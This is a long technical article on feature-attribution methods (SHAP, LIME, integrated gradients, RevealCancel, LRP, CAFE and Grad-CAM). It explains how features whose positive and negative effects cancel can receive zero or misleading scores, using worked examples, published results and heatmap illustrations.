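The +1 is the feature's effect when the other feature is present, and the −1 is its effect when the other is absent. The coefficient is 0 with equal weights (r = 1), 0.33 at r = 0.5, and 0.82 at r = 0.1. As r approaches zero, the coefficient approaches 1, which is the drop in output from removing that feature alone. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) argues that LIME in general becomes this leave-one-out method as its kernel narrows.

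A narrow kernel removes the misleading zero, but only by excluding the context in which the feature has a negative effect. The reader sees a score of +0.82 and still can't tell that the feature has opposite effects in different contexts.

Some kernel widths can also produce a zero by accident. If a feature's effect is +1 when the other feature is present and −2 when it is absent, the coefficient is exactly zero at r = 0.5 and positive for any narrower kernel. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that some widths can erase an important feature from LIME explanations of tabular data, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) also found widths at which coefficients are zero. Refitting with a few different widths is an easy way to catch this.

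### A normal temperature and a fever-reducing drug

Dejl and colleagues describe a model that predicts a hospital patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug may cancel this effect. The researchers argue that a faithful explanation should show this conflict instead of assigning no effect to both the temperature and the drug.

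To see what the standard methods do, suppose that a normal temperature lowers the logit for death by 1, but only in patients who have not taken the drug. The baseline is a patient with a raised temperature who has not taken the drug. A patient with a normal temperature who has taken the drug has the same logit as the baseline patient.

SHAP gives the temperature −0.5, the average of its contribution if added before the drug (−1) and after it (0). The drug gets +0.5, the average of its contribution if added first (0) and second (+1). SHAP reveals a conflict in this case because the two features play different roles. But a doctor could take the −0.5 to mean that the temperature is somewhat reassuring, even though it makes no difference to the prediction once the patient has taken the drug.

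Integrated gradients can miss the conflict completely. Let T be 1 for a normal temperature and D be 1 if the patient has taken the drug, and suppose the network computes −ReLU(T − D). When both are 1, they rise together along the path from the baseline, so the ReLU's input stays at zero. Software normally treats the ReLU's gradient at zero as zero, so both features get zero attribution.

A sentence can explain the case better than either pair of numbers: "A normal temperature would usually lower this patient's risk score by 1, but it doesn't change the score here because of the fever-reducing drug."

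### The case for net scores

Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must return these zeros. XNOR has the same output at (1,1) and (0,0), so completeness requires the attributions to add up to zero. The two features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires their attributions to be equal, and therefore both zero.

Linearity leads to the same result for (x₁ − x₂)², which expands to x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a contribution of +1 from the first term, 0 from the second and −1 from the third, so its total attribution is zero.

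Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness especially desirable when people use a model's score as a number, as in setting insurance premiums. If a customer pays the baseline premium, the surcharges and discounts in the explanation should cancel out.

Net scores also keep attributions from depending on irrelevant details of how a network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be the same for any two networks that always give the same outputs. Suppose a network adds 5x along one internal route and subtracts 5x along another. The input x never affects the output, so its net score is zero. But when x is 1, a tally of the two routes would report five points of evidence on each side.

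A score of zero therefore correctly describes a feature's average net effect, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the feature. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that is enough to guarantee the prediction. For every even number of features from four upwards, the paper proves that there are yes-or-no functions in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. In one of its constructions, the feature's effect in each context exactly cancels its effect in a paired context. The proof doesn't show that trained models often resemble these functions.

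In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove more broadly that for moderately rich model classes, including neural networks, every complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This applies to tasks such as finding spurious features and advising people how to change a decision. They recommend defining the task precisely, because repeatedly running the model on suitable inputs can then work better than a complex attribution method.

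That seems a good reason to supplement net scores rather than abandon them. CAFE, the method Dejl and colleagues propose, scores supporting and opposing evidence separately and still satisfies completeness.

### How to check a score that is close to zero

The easiest test is to replace features with their baseline values, first one at a time and then in pairs. The table shows the resulting change in output for four functions at the input (1,1).

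| Function | SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ | Remove x₁ | Remove x₂ | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XNOR | 0 and 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | +0.5 and +0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| OR | +0.5 and +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Removing one feature is enough to distinguish XNOR from a constant. Removing pairs of features matters too, because in the OR function either feature is enough to keep the output at 1, so removing just one changes nothing.

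A second test is to compare a feature's effect alone with its effect in the complete input. Mohammadi reports both effects beside every Shapley value. In the flight question, "$350", the price of the competing flight, had a Shapley value of −0.03. Adding it alone to a prompt of placeholders lowered the cheaper flight's logit by 0.25, but in the complete prompt it raised that logit by 1.50, as one would expect from a competing flight's price.

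Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses the same comparison to label features, and calls a feature "reversed" if the two effects have opposite signs. One of Oh's test functions is 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂. If both inputs are 0.9 and the background values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the effect of x₁ is +0.20 alone and −0.28 in context. Its SHAP value is the average, −0.04. In a test of identifying interaction types in synthetic data, the method labelled every reversed feature correctly. In a separate test comparing the labels for random forests with those for the true functions, it recovered 80 per cent of the reversed features.

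Comparing a feature's effect only on its own and in the complete input can miss a change of sign in between. Consider a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. At (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros, each feature has an effect of +1 when no other feature is present, −1 when exactly one other is present, and +1 when both others are present.

Splitting the marginal contributions by sign before averaging covers all the contexts:

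φᵢ⁺ = Σ over S of w(S) × max( Δᵢ(S), 0 )

φᵢ⁻ = Σ over S of w(S) × max( −Δᵢ(S), 0 )

Here Δᵢ(S) is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S, and w(S) is the usual Shapley weight. The SHAP value is φᵢ⁺ − φᵢ⁻. Both totals are 0.5 for each XNOR feature and zero for a feature the model ignores. Software that estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders already calculates the changes Δᵢ(S), so it only has to store them.

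Mohammadi found that changing "costs $200" to "costs only $200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi then repeated the test in all 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce. The word "only" had a Shapley value of just 0.03, even though it raised the probability in 347 wordings, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

Noise can produce the same pattern, because random errors in both directions add to both totals. When Oh labelled features by a majority vote over individual background cases, the labels for fitted models matched the true function in 42 to 52 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to 95 per cent when Oh averaged the effects first, estimated their uncertainty and ignored very small effects. It is therefore better to average over background cases within each context, then split the averages by sign across contexts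 and state the smallest effect that counts. Because this averaging can hide real reversals, Oh also reports the average absolute size of the interaction.

Interaction values help to find the feature responsible for a reversal. For two features, the interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For XNOR, the interaction between the two features is +2. Each feature has an effect of −1 alone and receives half of the interaction, +1, so its SHAP value is zero. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) prove in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that Shapley values always divide each interaction equally among the features involved.

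Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a neural network's integrated-gradients attributions, a method they call Integrated Hessians. When a language model classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, the method showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" by itself counted against that label. The second derivatives of ReLU networks are zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, which doesn't require retraining.

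Pairs of features that interact in different ways can have the same interaction value. Oh compares an OR function with both inputs on and an AND function with only x₁ on. If each input is on in half of the background cases, the interaction is −0.25 in both. In the OR function, the second input makes the first unnecessary, while in the AND function, the first input has no effect because the second is off. Removing the features one at a time and then together distinguishes the two cases.

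Nearly equal SHAP values often hide such differences. Oh used random forests trained on four real datasets to compare pairs of features whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10 per cent. Between 45 and 57 per cent of the pairs had different labels. This suggests that a single score leaves out a lot in ordinary tabular models, but the figures do not measure how often evidence cancels, because the labels include several kinds of interaction besides reversal and Oh kept only labels with high confidence.

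### Why the positive and negative totals are not unique

Once the user has fixed the output, the features and the way of removing them, the Shapley axioms determine a single net score. They do not determine how to divide that score into support and opposition. For x₁ in (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), reasonable procedures give different totals:

| Way of splitting the zero | Support | Opposition |
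|---|---|---|
| By sign along the path of integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |
| By sign across the two orders of adding features | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Main effect and interaction from Integrated Hessians | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect alone and half of the interaction | 1 | 1 |

Even the list of interactions can vary. On binary inputs, the same function can be written as "x₁ or x₂" minus "x₁ and x₂". Sharing those two effects equally between the inputs gives x₁ positive and negative totals of 0.5 each, instead of 1 each. Zheng and colleagues divide the output into AND and OR effects by fitting parameters to minimize the total size of the effects. Preferring simple explanations is sensible, but a different preference would produce a different split.

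The positive and negative totals also depend on how finely the model is divided. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) examined a neuron in a digit classifier that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3". The 16,384 routes from that neuron to the logit carried strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Grouping the routes by the neurons they passed through made both totals smaller but left the net contribution unchanged. Finer splitting can never reduce either total, because it only exposes effects that had offset each other within a group. Liu and colleagues chose this neuron because it was active but had little effect, so the example doesn't show how common such cancellation is.

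Benchmarks have to choose a split too. *XAI-Units* (2025) includes a test in which one feature cancels another. It defines the correct scores by removing the cancelling feature first and the other second. In the hospital example, this gives +1 for the drug and −1 for the temperature. By that standard, SHAP's +0.5 and −0.5 have the right signs but are half the correct size.

Anyone who publishes positive and negative totals should therefore state the rule that produced them, and shouldn't compare their sizes with totals from another method. Most readers will find it clearer to see the net score together with the feature's effect on its own and its effect in the complete input. Anyone with access to the model can reproduce those two effects by changing the input and running the model again.

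## Computing separate positive and negative scores for each feature

Splitting Shapley values by sign takes many runs of the model. If a neural network's weights are available, a faster method is to keep two totals at every neuron, one for the inputs that raise its value and one for the inputs that lower it, and carry both totals through the network.

The difficult step is handling the activation function, such as ReLU, which turns the sum of a neuron's inputs into its output. When the sum is negative, ReLU outputs zero, so a method that tracks only the net signal has nothing to attribute. A method that keeps separate positive and negative totals needs a rule for assigning credit to that neuron's inputs.

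### RevealCancel

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, passes the difference between the output and the baseline output back through the network, layer by layer. One of its rules, RevealCancel, groups each neuron's inputs by sign. P is the sum of the changes that push the neuron up relative to the baseline, and N is the size of the sum of the changes that push it down. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, give formulas that amount to

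Δy⁺ = ½ [ σ(z₀ + P) − σ(z₀) ] + ½ [ σ(z₀ + P − N) − σ(z₀ − N) ]

Δy⁻ = ½ [ σ(z₀ − N) − σ(z₀) ] + ½ [ σ(z₀ + P − N) − σ(z₀ + P) ]

Here σ is the activation function and z₀ is its input at the baseline. The two results are the Shapley values of a game with two players, P and N.

Suppose a ReLU neuron adds up the contributions from the loan example, with a baseline of 0. For applicant B, P is 3.1 and N is 2.6, so the neuron outputs 0.5. The supporting inputs raise the output by 3.1 if they are added first and by 0.5 if they are added second, which averages to +1.8. The opposing input, debt, changes nothing if it is added first, because the output is already zero, and lowers the output by 2.6 if it is added second, which averages to −1.3. DeepLIFT then divides the +1.8 among the supporting inputs in proportion to their size and assigns the −1.3 to debt.

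Deng and colleagues show that several methods split the change in a neuron's output, Δy, into a positive and a negative part, then divide each part among the inputs of that sign. The methods differ only in how they make the split. LRP-αβ, a version of an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), uses αΔy for the positive part and −βΔy for the negative part, where α − β = 1. Setting β to zero leaves only positive scores.

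LRP-αβ gives both positive and negative scores when β is above zero, but their totals do not measure the evidence on each side. Applicant A's and applicant B's neurons both output 0.5, so with α = 2 and β = 1 both get totals of +1.0 and −0.5, even though A has only 0.7 of support and 0.2 of opposition. The ratio between the two totals is always α to β, which the developer chooses.

Deng and colleagues compare the methods by approximating the network with a polynomial. A term that contains only one feature is credited to that feature, and a term that contains several is divided among them. For example, if the term is x₁x₂x₃² and only x₂ pushes the neuron down, integrated gradients divides the term by exponent, giving ¼ to x₁, ¼ to x₂ and ½ to x₃. Shapley values give each feature ⅓. RevealCancel gives half to x₂, the only feature in the opposing group, and divides the other half into ⅙ for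 x₁ and ⅓ for x₃. Deng and colleagues accept all three divisions because each credits the term only to the features in it. They reject LRP-αβ because it credits supporting features with effects that came from opposing ones.

In the hospital example, where a fever-reducing drug cancels the effect of a normal temperature, RevealCancel gives −0.5 and +0.5, the same as SHAP, while integrated gradients gives two zeros. But RevealCancel still ends with one score per feature. XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal, can be built from two ReLU neurons:

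output = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For the input (1,1), RevealCancel assigns x₁ a contribution of −0.5 to the output through one neuron and +0.5 through the other. These add to zero, so the total score for x₁ doesn't show the cancellation between neurons, although the rule does reveal the cancellation inside each neuron.

### How CAFE carries two totals to the output

CAFE, short for Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations, keeps the positive and negative totals apart until the end. Dejl and colleagues define it with three rules.

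The input rule compares each feature with its baseline value x′:

s⁺ = max(x − x′, 0), s⁻ = max(x′ − x, 0)

The rule for linear layers multiplies these totals by the network's weights w. A positive weight keeps support as support, and a negative weight turns it into opposition:

new s⁺ = Σ [ max(w, 0) × s⁺ + max(−w, 0) × s⁻ ] + max(b, 0)

new s⁻ = Σ [ max(−w, 0) × s⁺ + max(w, 0) × s⁻ ] + max(−b, 0)

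Here b is the neuron's bias term, a constant it adds regardless of the input. CAFE reports the effect of the bias terms as a pair of scores separate from the feature scores.

The activation rule uses two estimates of how much support and opposition gets through the neuron. The linear flows count only effects that are visible in the neuron's present output. CAFE takes the average slope of the activation function between the baseline and the present input, and multiplies it by P and by N. The peak flows also count cancelled effects: how far the output would have moved if only the supporting inputs, or only the opposing ones, had been present. CAFE clips the linear flows so that they never exceed the peak flows. It then mixes the two:

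flow = (1 − c) × linear flow + c × peak flow

The user sets c, the conflict sensitivity, between 0 and 1. Finally, CAFE divides each flow among the features in proportion to their shares of P or N.

The rule is much simpler for ReLU neurons with a baseline of zero. If P is larger than N, the neuron is active, and the linear and peak flows are both P for support and N for opposition. Otherwise, the neuron outputs zero. The linear flows are then zero, and the peak flows are P for both support and opposition, because the supporting inputs could have raised the output by P and the opposing inputs removed all of that increase. In such a network, c therefore has a direct effect only at neurons that output zero, where CAFE reports c × P of support and the same amount of opposition.

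The table applies the rules to the loan neuron. Each cell lists support first, then opposition. In the last column, applicant B owes another 6,000 dollars, which switches the neuron off.

| Method | A (0.7 against 0.2) | B (3.1 against 2.6) | B with more debt (3.1 against 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.7 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 2.6 | 0 / 0 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |
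| RevealCancel | 0.6 / 0.1 | 1.8 / 1.3 | 1.55 / 1.55 |
| CAFE, c = 0 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 2.6 | 0 / 0 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 2.6 | 1.55 / 1.55 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.7 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 2.6 | 3.1 / 3.1 |

While the neuron is active, integrated gradients separates positive and negative evidence correctly, and CAFE adds nothing. The neuron switches off when B's additional debt passes 5,000 dollars, and the scores from integrated gradients then drop from about 3.1 on each side to zero, although the applicant has barely changed. CAFE with c = 1 avoids this jump.

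The revised version of the paper, *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), adds a conflict score to CAFE's output. This is the smaller of the total support and the total opposition. It is 0.2 for A and 2.6 for B, although their net scores are the same. The revision also makes the method faster. The original carried a pair of totals for every feature through every layer, so the computation grew with the number of features. The revision carries one pair per neuron forwards, then divides these totals among the features in a single backward pass.

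Switched-off neurons are common. Dejl and colleagues found that an average of 49 per cent of neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks, and 30 per cent in FT-Transformers (transformers for tabular data), output zero despite receiving non-zero inputs. They describe all of these neurons as engaged in a conflict, which seems slightly too strong, since a neuron whose inputs all push its output down would also output zero without any cancellation. The percentages also don't show how much the cancelled effects could have changed the final output.

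### XNOR

At the input (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0), each of the two ReLU neurons in the XNOR network receives one unit of support and one of opposition. With c = 1, CAFE passes both through to the output. x₁ contributes one unit of support to the neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ and one unit of opposition to the other neuron. Each neuron has an output weight of −1, which turns support into opposition and opposition into support. The neurons' roles are reversed for x₂, so each feature ends with scores of +1 and −1. The network's constant of 1 gets a score of +1.

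With c = 0.5, each feature gets a positive score of +0.5 and a negative score of −0.5, the same totals as splitting its Shapley value by sign. With c = 0, both features get zeros, as they do from integrated gradients.

CAFE's scores satisfy completeness, but they add up to a different total from those of SHAP or integrated gradients because Dejl and colleagues take the baseline output from a copy of the network with every bias term set to zero. For XNOR, that baseline output is 0, and the constant accounts for the whole output of 1. In the original network, the baseline output is already 1, so there is no difference to explain. Both conventions are valid, but a chart that shows both sets of scores needs a note explaining the difference.

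### What a score of 49.16 means

The second test network of Dejl and colleagues has a single neuron:

output = GELU(50x₁ − 51x₂)

GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs and approaches zero again for very negative ones. Moving from the baseline (1,1) to the input (2,2) lowers the neuron's input from −1 to −2 and raises its output from −0.16 to −0.05.

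| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −8.52 | +8.69 |
| Integrated gradients | −5.66 | +5.77 |
| LRP | +2.28 | −2.32 |
| RevealCancel | +24.56 | −24.44 |
| CAFE, c = 0 | +0 / −0.05 | +0.16 / −0 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | +49.16 / −0.05 | +0.16 / −49.16 |

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, since −5.66 and +5.77 add up to the rise of 0.11. But the individual scores are hard to interpret. Along the path, the output rises by about 0.113 while the neuron's input falls by 1. Integrated gradients multiplies this small slope by the large weights, 50 and −51, producing two large scores that almost cancel. Dejl and colleagues call this attribution score explosion. They point out that x₂, which can only push the neuron's input down, can't raise the output by more than 0.16, because GELU never rises above zero on that side. CAFE's clipping keeps every score at c = 0 from exceeding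 this limit.

The 49.16 is how much x₁ would have raised the output if x₂ had stayed at its baseline value. In this network, we can check the number by running the model on (2,1), where the neuron's input and output are both 49, a rise of 49.16 from −0.16. For the actual input, x₁ has a small negative effect. Moving it back to 1 would raise the output from −0.05 to 0, which matches CAFE's score of −0.05.

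RevealCancel's scores are the exact Shapley values here. The score for x₁, 24.56, is the average of its effect alone (+49.16) and its effect in the complete input (−0.05). CAFE with c = 1 reports the two effects separately, which makes them much easier to understand. Readers still need to know that +49.16 is x₁'s effect in a different input. Labeling it "evidence for this prediction" would be seriously misleading, because the output moved by only 0.11.

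### Results on synthetic data

Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE on data with planted conflicts. Each dataset has between two and five numerical features, and each of these has a switch that cancels its effect. The label is

y = sum of wᵢxᵢ over all features whose switch is off

They generated five datasets of 10,000 samples for each setting, trained small networks that predicted the labels accurately, and compared each method's scores with the scores they defined as true. The table gives the root-mean-square error. Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orders of features, had the lowest error of the nine existing methods in every setting.

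| Network | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 0.75 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 features | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.85 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| ReLU, 5 features | 2.06 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| GELU, 2 features | 3.07 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| GELU, 5 features | 2.03 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

With c = 1, CAFE reduced the error in the smallest ReLU network from 1.59 to 0.35. Its advantage was smaller in the larger GELU networks, where c = 0.75 did better than c = 1. Dejl and colleagues suggest that these networks may not reproduce the process behind the data exactly, or that c = 1 overestimates some conflicts. With c = 0.5, CAFE was slightly worse than Shapley sampling in all the ReLU networks. The comparison left out RevealCancel, the competitor most similar to CAFE in design, because its only available software was too old to run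 with the rest.

This ranking depends largely on how the true scores are defined. The paper's supplement gives a numerical feature its full score of wᵢxᵢ even when its switch is on, and gives the switch the opposite score. By that definition, as with the XAI-Units benchmark, SHAP's scores in the hospital example are only half the correct size even when calculated exactly, and the zeros from integrated gradients are off by twice as much as SHAP's scores. The measured errors fit this pattern well. In the smallest ReLU network, the error of integrated gradients is exactly twice that of Shapley sampling.

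The test therefore assumes that cancelled effects should count in full. If only the effects left in the present prediction after cancellation counted, both true scores for a cancelled pair would be zero, and the zeros from integrated gradients would be correct. The results are good evidence that CAFE can recover a cancelled effect from a trained network, as Dejl and colleagues designed it to do, but they are not evidence that Shapley values are inaccurate.

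Dejl and colleagues subtracted CAFE's negative totals from its positive ones before measuring the error, to compare it fairly with methods that return one score. They did the same in their tests on real data. Neither set of tests checks whether the two separate totals are right.

### Results on real data

No one knows the true scores for a model trained on real data, so Dejl and colleagues measured infidelity instead. They changed the inputs at random and checked how well the attributions predicted the resulting change in output. The revised paper covers seven datasets. The table shows the results for feed-forward networks with the smaller of the two input changes tested, and lower numbers are again better.

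| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | CAFE, c = 0 | CAFE, c = 0.5 | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12.01 | 11.92 | 12.85 | 11.94 | 12.06 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 13.81 | 12.39 | 14.52 | 11.89 | 12.13 |
| Adult (income) | 27.578 | 27.598 | 27.554 | 27.549 | 27.552 |
| German Credit | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
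| Titanic (passengers) | 4.82 | 5.17 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 5.26 |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 618.00 | 577.80 | 616.77 | 605.52 | 617.01 |

CAFE with c = 0.5 clearly outperforms the other methods only on HELOC, where its infidelity is 14 per cent lower than that of integrated gradients. It ties with other methods on German Credit and Titanic, and the differences on Adult are too small to matter. GradientSHAP, a faster relative of SHAP, narrowly beat CAFE on Adult in the first version of the paper, but the order is reversed in the revision. Shapley sampling has the lowest infidelity on Covertype and, by a small margin, on COMPAS.

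In the FT-Transformers, CAFE with c = 0.5 beat the other fast methods on five of the seven datasets. Integrated gradients did better on Adult (5.61 against CAFE's 5.68), and DeepLIFT's older Rescale rule did better on MIMIC-IV (5.90 against 6.06). Shapley sampling, which is much slower, again did best on Covertype.

The best setting for c differs between the two kinds of test. Full credit for cancelled effects gave the lowest errors on most of the synthetic data, but on MIMIC-IV and Titanic it predicted changes in feed-forward networks' output worse than no credit. Dejl and colleagues explain this by the noisier and more complex conflicts in real data. Another likely reason is that a random change to the input releases a cancelled effect only some of the time, so partial credit predicts the average change better.

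In feed-forward networks, setting c to 1 produced the most robust scores, meaning those that changed least when the input changed slightly. This is probably because it avoids the sudden drop to zero seen in the loan neuron.

The two totals behind the conflict score may also carry information that a single output score lacks. Dejl and colleagues trained an image classifier on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, in which both digits indicated the label. They then replaced the lower digit with either a random digit or a picture of clothing. The highest logit fell by a similar amount in both cases. Conflict between the network's internal features tended to rise with the random digit, which pointed to a different label, but not with the clothing. They describe this work as exploratory.

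### Where CAFE's totals mislead

Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE with c = 1 never hides a conflict inside a single neuron, provided that the network uses ReLU and the baseline is zero. The proof doesn't extend to the whole network, because CAFE looks at one neuron at a time. They give the example

output = ReLU( −ReLU(1 − x) )

This network outputs zero for every value of x, yet at x = 1, CAFE with c = 1 gives x a score of +1 and the bias term a score of −1. Inside the inner neuron, x cancels the constant, and CAFE treats this cancellation as an effect that could have reached the output, even though the outer ReLU would have blocked it.

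The scores can also differ between networks that produce the same outputs. The formula 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) matches XNOR for all four combinations of 0 and 1. For the input (1,1), CAFE gives each feature +2 and −1 in this version, for every value of c. In the other version, it gives each feature +1 and −1 when c = 1, so the net score changes from 0 to +1 between the two. CAFE's totals therefore describe how a particular network computes its output, and they can't support a claim about the relationship between inputs and outputs alone.

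CAFE can also miss effects. Suppose two features contribute −2 and −5 to a GELU neuron with a baseline of zero. The neuron's input is −7 and its output is practically zero, so CAFE gives both features scores of zero. But the first feature alone would have lowered the output to −0.05. Dejl and colleagues chose not to extend the rule to catch such cases because they judged that the extra complexity wasn't worth it.

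Unlike SHAP and LIME, CAFE needs access to the network's weights and activations, so it can't explain a random forest or a model available only through a commercial interface. Dejl and colleagues tested it mainly on tabular data, with some preliminary work on images. They say user studies are still needed to test whether seeing conflicts and bias effects helps people understand a model better.

Some related methods have similar names or aims but produce different outputs. SpArX represents a whole network as a graph of supporting and attacking arguments. This graph contains more detail than two scores per feature, but the method does not scale to transformers, according to Dejl and colleagues. Bias Back-propagation assigns the effects of bias terms to the input features, whereas CAFE lists them separately. In a method's description, "bias" can mean these constant terms in the network, unfairness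 towards a group of people, or a distorted balance between positive and negative evidence, so it helps to check which meaning is intended.

### Choosing c

Dejl and colleagues recommend c = 0 for users who want to ignore conflicts, c = 1 for those who want to see them in full, and c = 0.5 for those without a preference. They also suggest tuning c to improve a chosen measure on validation data. A good score on that measure is then no longer independent evidence that the explanation is good, so the final check should use new cases and preferably a different measure.

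Setting c = 0.5 is reasonable for a single net score used to predict how the output responds to changes, but it is less suitable for a person who wants to understand one decision. In the GELU example, it gives x₁ a positive score of 24.58, which is neither x₁'s effect on the current output nor its effect alone.

For that reader, I would run CAFE once at c = 0 and once at c = 1, and show the results under separate headings. The first would list the scores at c = 0 as effects on this prediction. The second would list whatever appears only at c = 1 as effects that may have cancelled out.

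Each large cancelled score can be checked by setting the opposing feature to its baseline value and running the model again. If the output moves by roughly the amount CAFE reported, the conflict affects the model's output. If the output doesn't move, as in the network that always outputs zero, the score describes only what happened inside the network, and an explanation of the decision should leave it out.

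## Reading image heatmaps that drop or fold in negative values

Most heatmaps for image classifiers show one value per location rather than separate totals for positive and negative evidence. The software has often set negative values to zero or taken absolute values before displaying the map. The meaning of a bright or dark area depends on which operation the software used and at what point in the calculation.

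### A dark area in Grad-CAM

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and we compute the Grad-CAM map for "cat". For simplicity, suppose also that the network's last convolutional layer has only two feature maps. One responds to catlike features and has weight +1, and the other responds to doglike features and has weight −1.

| Region | Catlike activation | Doglike activation | Weighted sum | After clipping |
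|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's ears | 3 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| Fur where the animals overlap | 3 | 2.8 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog's muzzle | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The muzzle lowers the cat score two thirds as much as the ears raise it, yet it gets the same zero as the wall. The overlapping fur looks almost irrelevant, although it contains as much catlike evidence as the ears. Only the muzzle's zero is due to the ReLU. In the fur, positive and negative evidence partly cancelled when the method added the two feature maps, so a map drawn before the ReLU would also show 0.2 there.

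Covering parts of the image can reveal the difference between the muzzle and the wall. In networks that average each final feature map and then apply a linear layer, Selvaraju and colleagues show that the map before the ReLU adds up to the class score, apart from a constant factor. Here the score is the average of the four sums, 0.3. Removing the muzzle's activations raises the score to 0.8, while removing the wall's activations leaves it unchanged. Selvaraju and colleagues make occlusion maps by masking one square of the image at a time, and they suggest that regions where masking raises the score may belong to confusing classes.

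The colours can also mislead. In Selvaraju and colleagues' occlusion maps, blue marks evidence for the class, but in their Grad-CAM maps, red marks a high score. The low end of a Grad-CAM scale, often coloured blue, means zero rather than evidence against the class.

A bright area doesn't show that the network gave the class a high probability, either. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted them. They present this as robustness, which is fair if the aim is to find the animals. But as an explanation of the network's answer, the cat map leaves out everything that put "airliner" so far ahead.

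### Why Grad-CAM clips

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the ReLU on the ImageNet challenge's localisation task. They kept the parts of each map above 15 per cent of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected area, and compared that box with the true one. The error was 59.65 per cent with the ReLU and 74.98 per cent without it. They attribute the difference to negative values that arise when the network confuses several classes in one image.

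Some of the difference could also come from rescaling. If software rescales the signed values in the example from a range of −2 to 3 to a range of 0 to 1, the wall gets a value of 0.4, well above the 15 per cent threshold, so the box would include it. Either way, the result supports clipping for drawing boxes, but it doesn't show that the negative regions had little effect on the score.

Clipped maps can also be enough to find a model's mistakes. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 image-search results for each. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The clipped map revealed the problem because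 the suspicious feature supported the predicted class. If long hair had mainly lowered the "doctor" score, the map for "doctor" would have left it out, and finding it would have required the map for "nurse".

### Clipping before the sum

Some of Grad-CAM's successors, such as Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, clip earlier, setting negative gradients to zero before adding the feature maps. The table repeats the example for both classes, with weights of −1 and +1 for "dog". Each cell gives the value for "cat", then "dog".

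| Region | Clip the sum | Clip the weights | Absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's ears | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Overlapping fur | 0.2 / 0 | 3 / 2.8 | 5.8 / 5.8 |
| Dog's muzzle | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Wall | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Dropping the negative weights makes the fur look like strong, unopposed evidence for both animals, even though it contains evidence for and against each. Using absolute weights makes the two maps identical, and they are brightest where the positive and negative evidence almost cancels.

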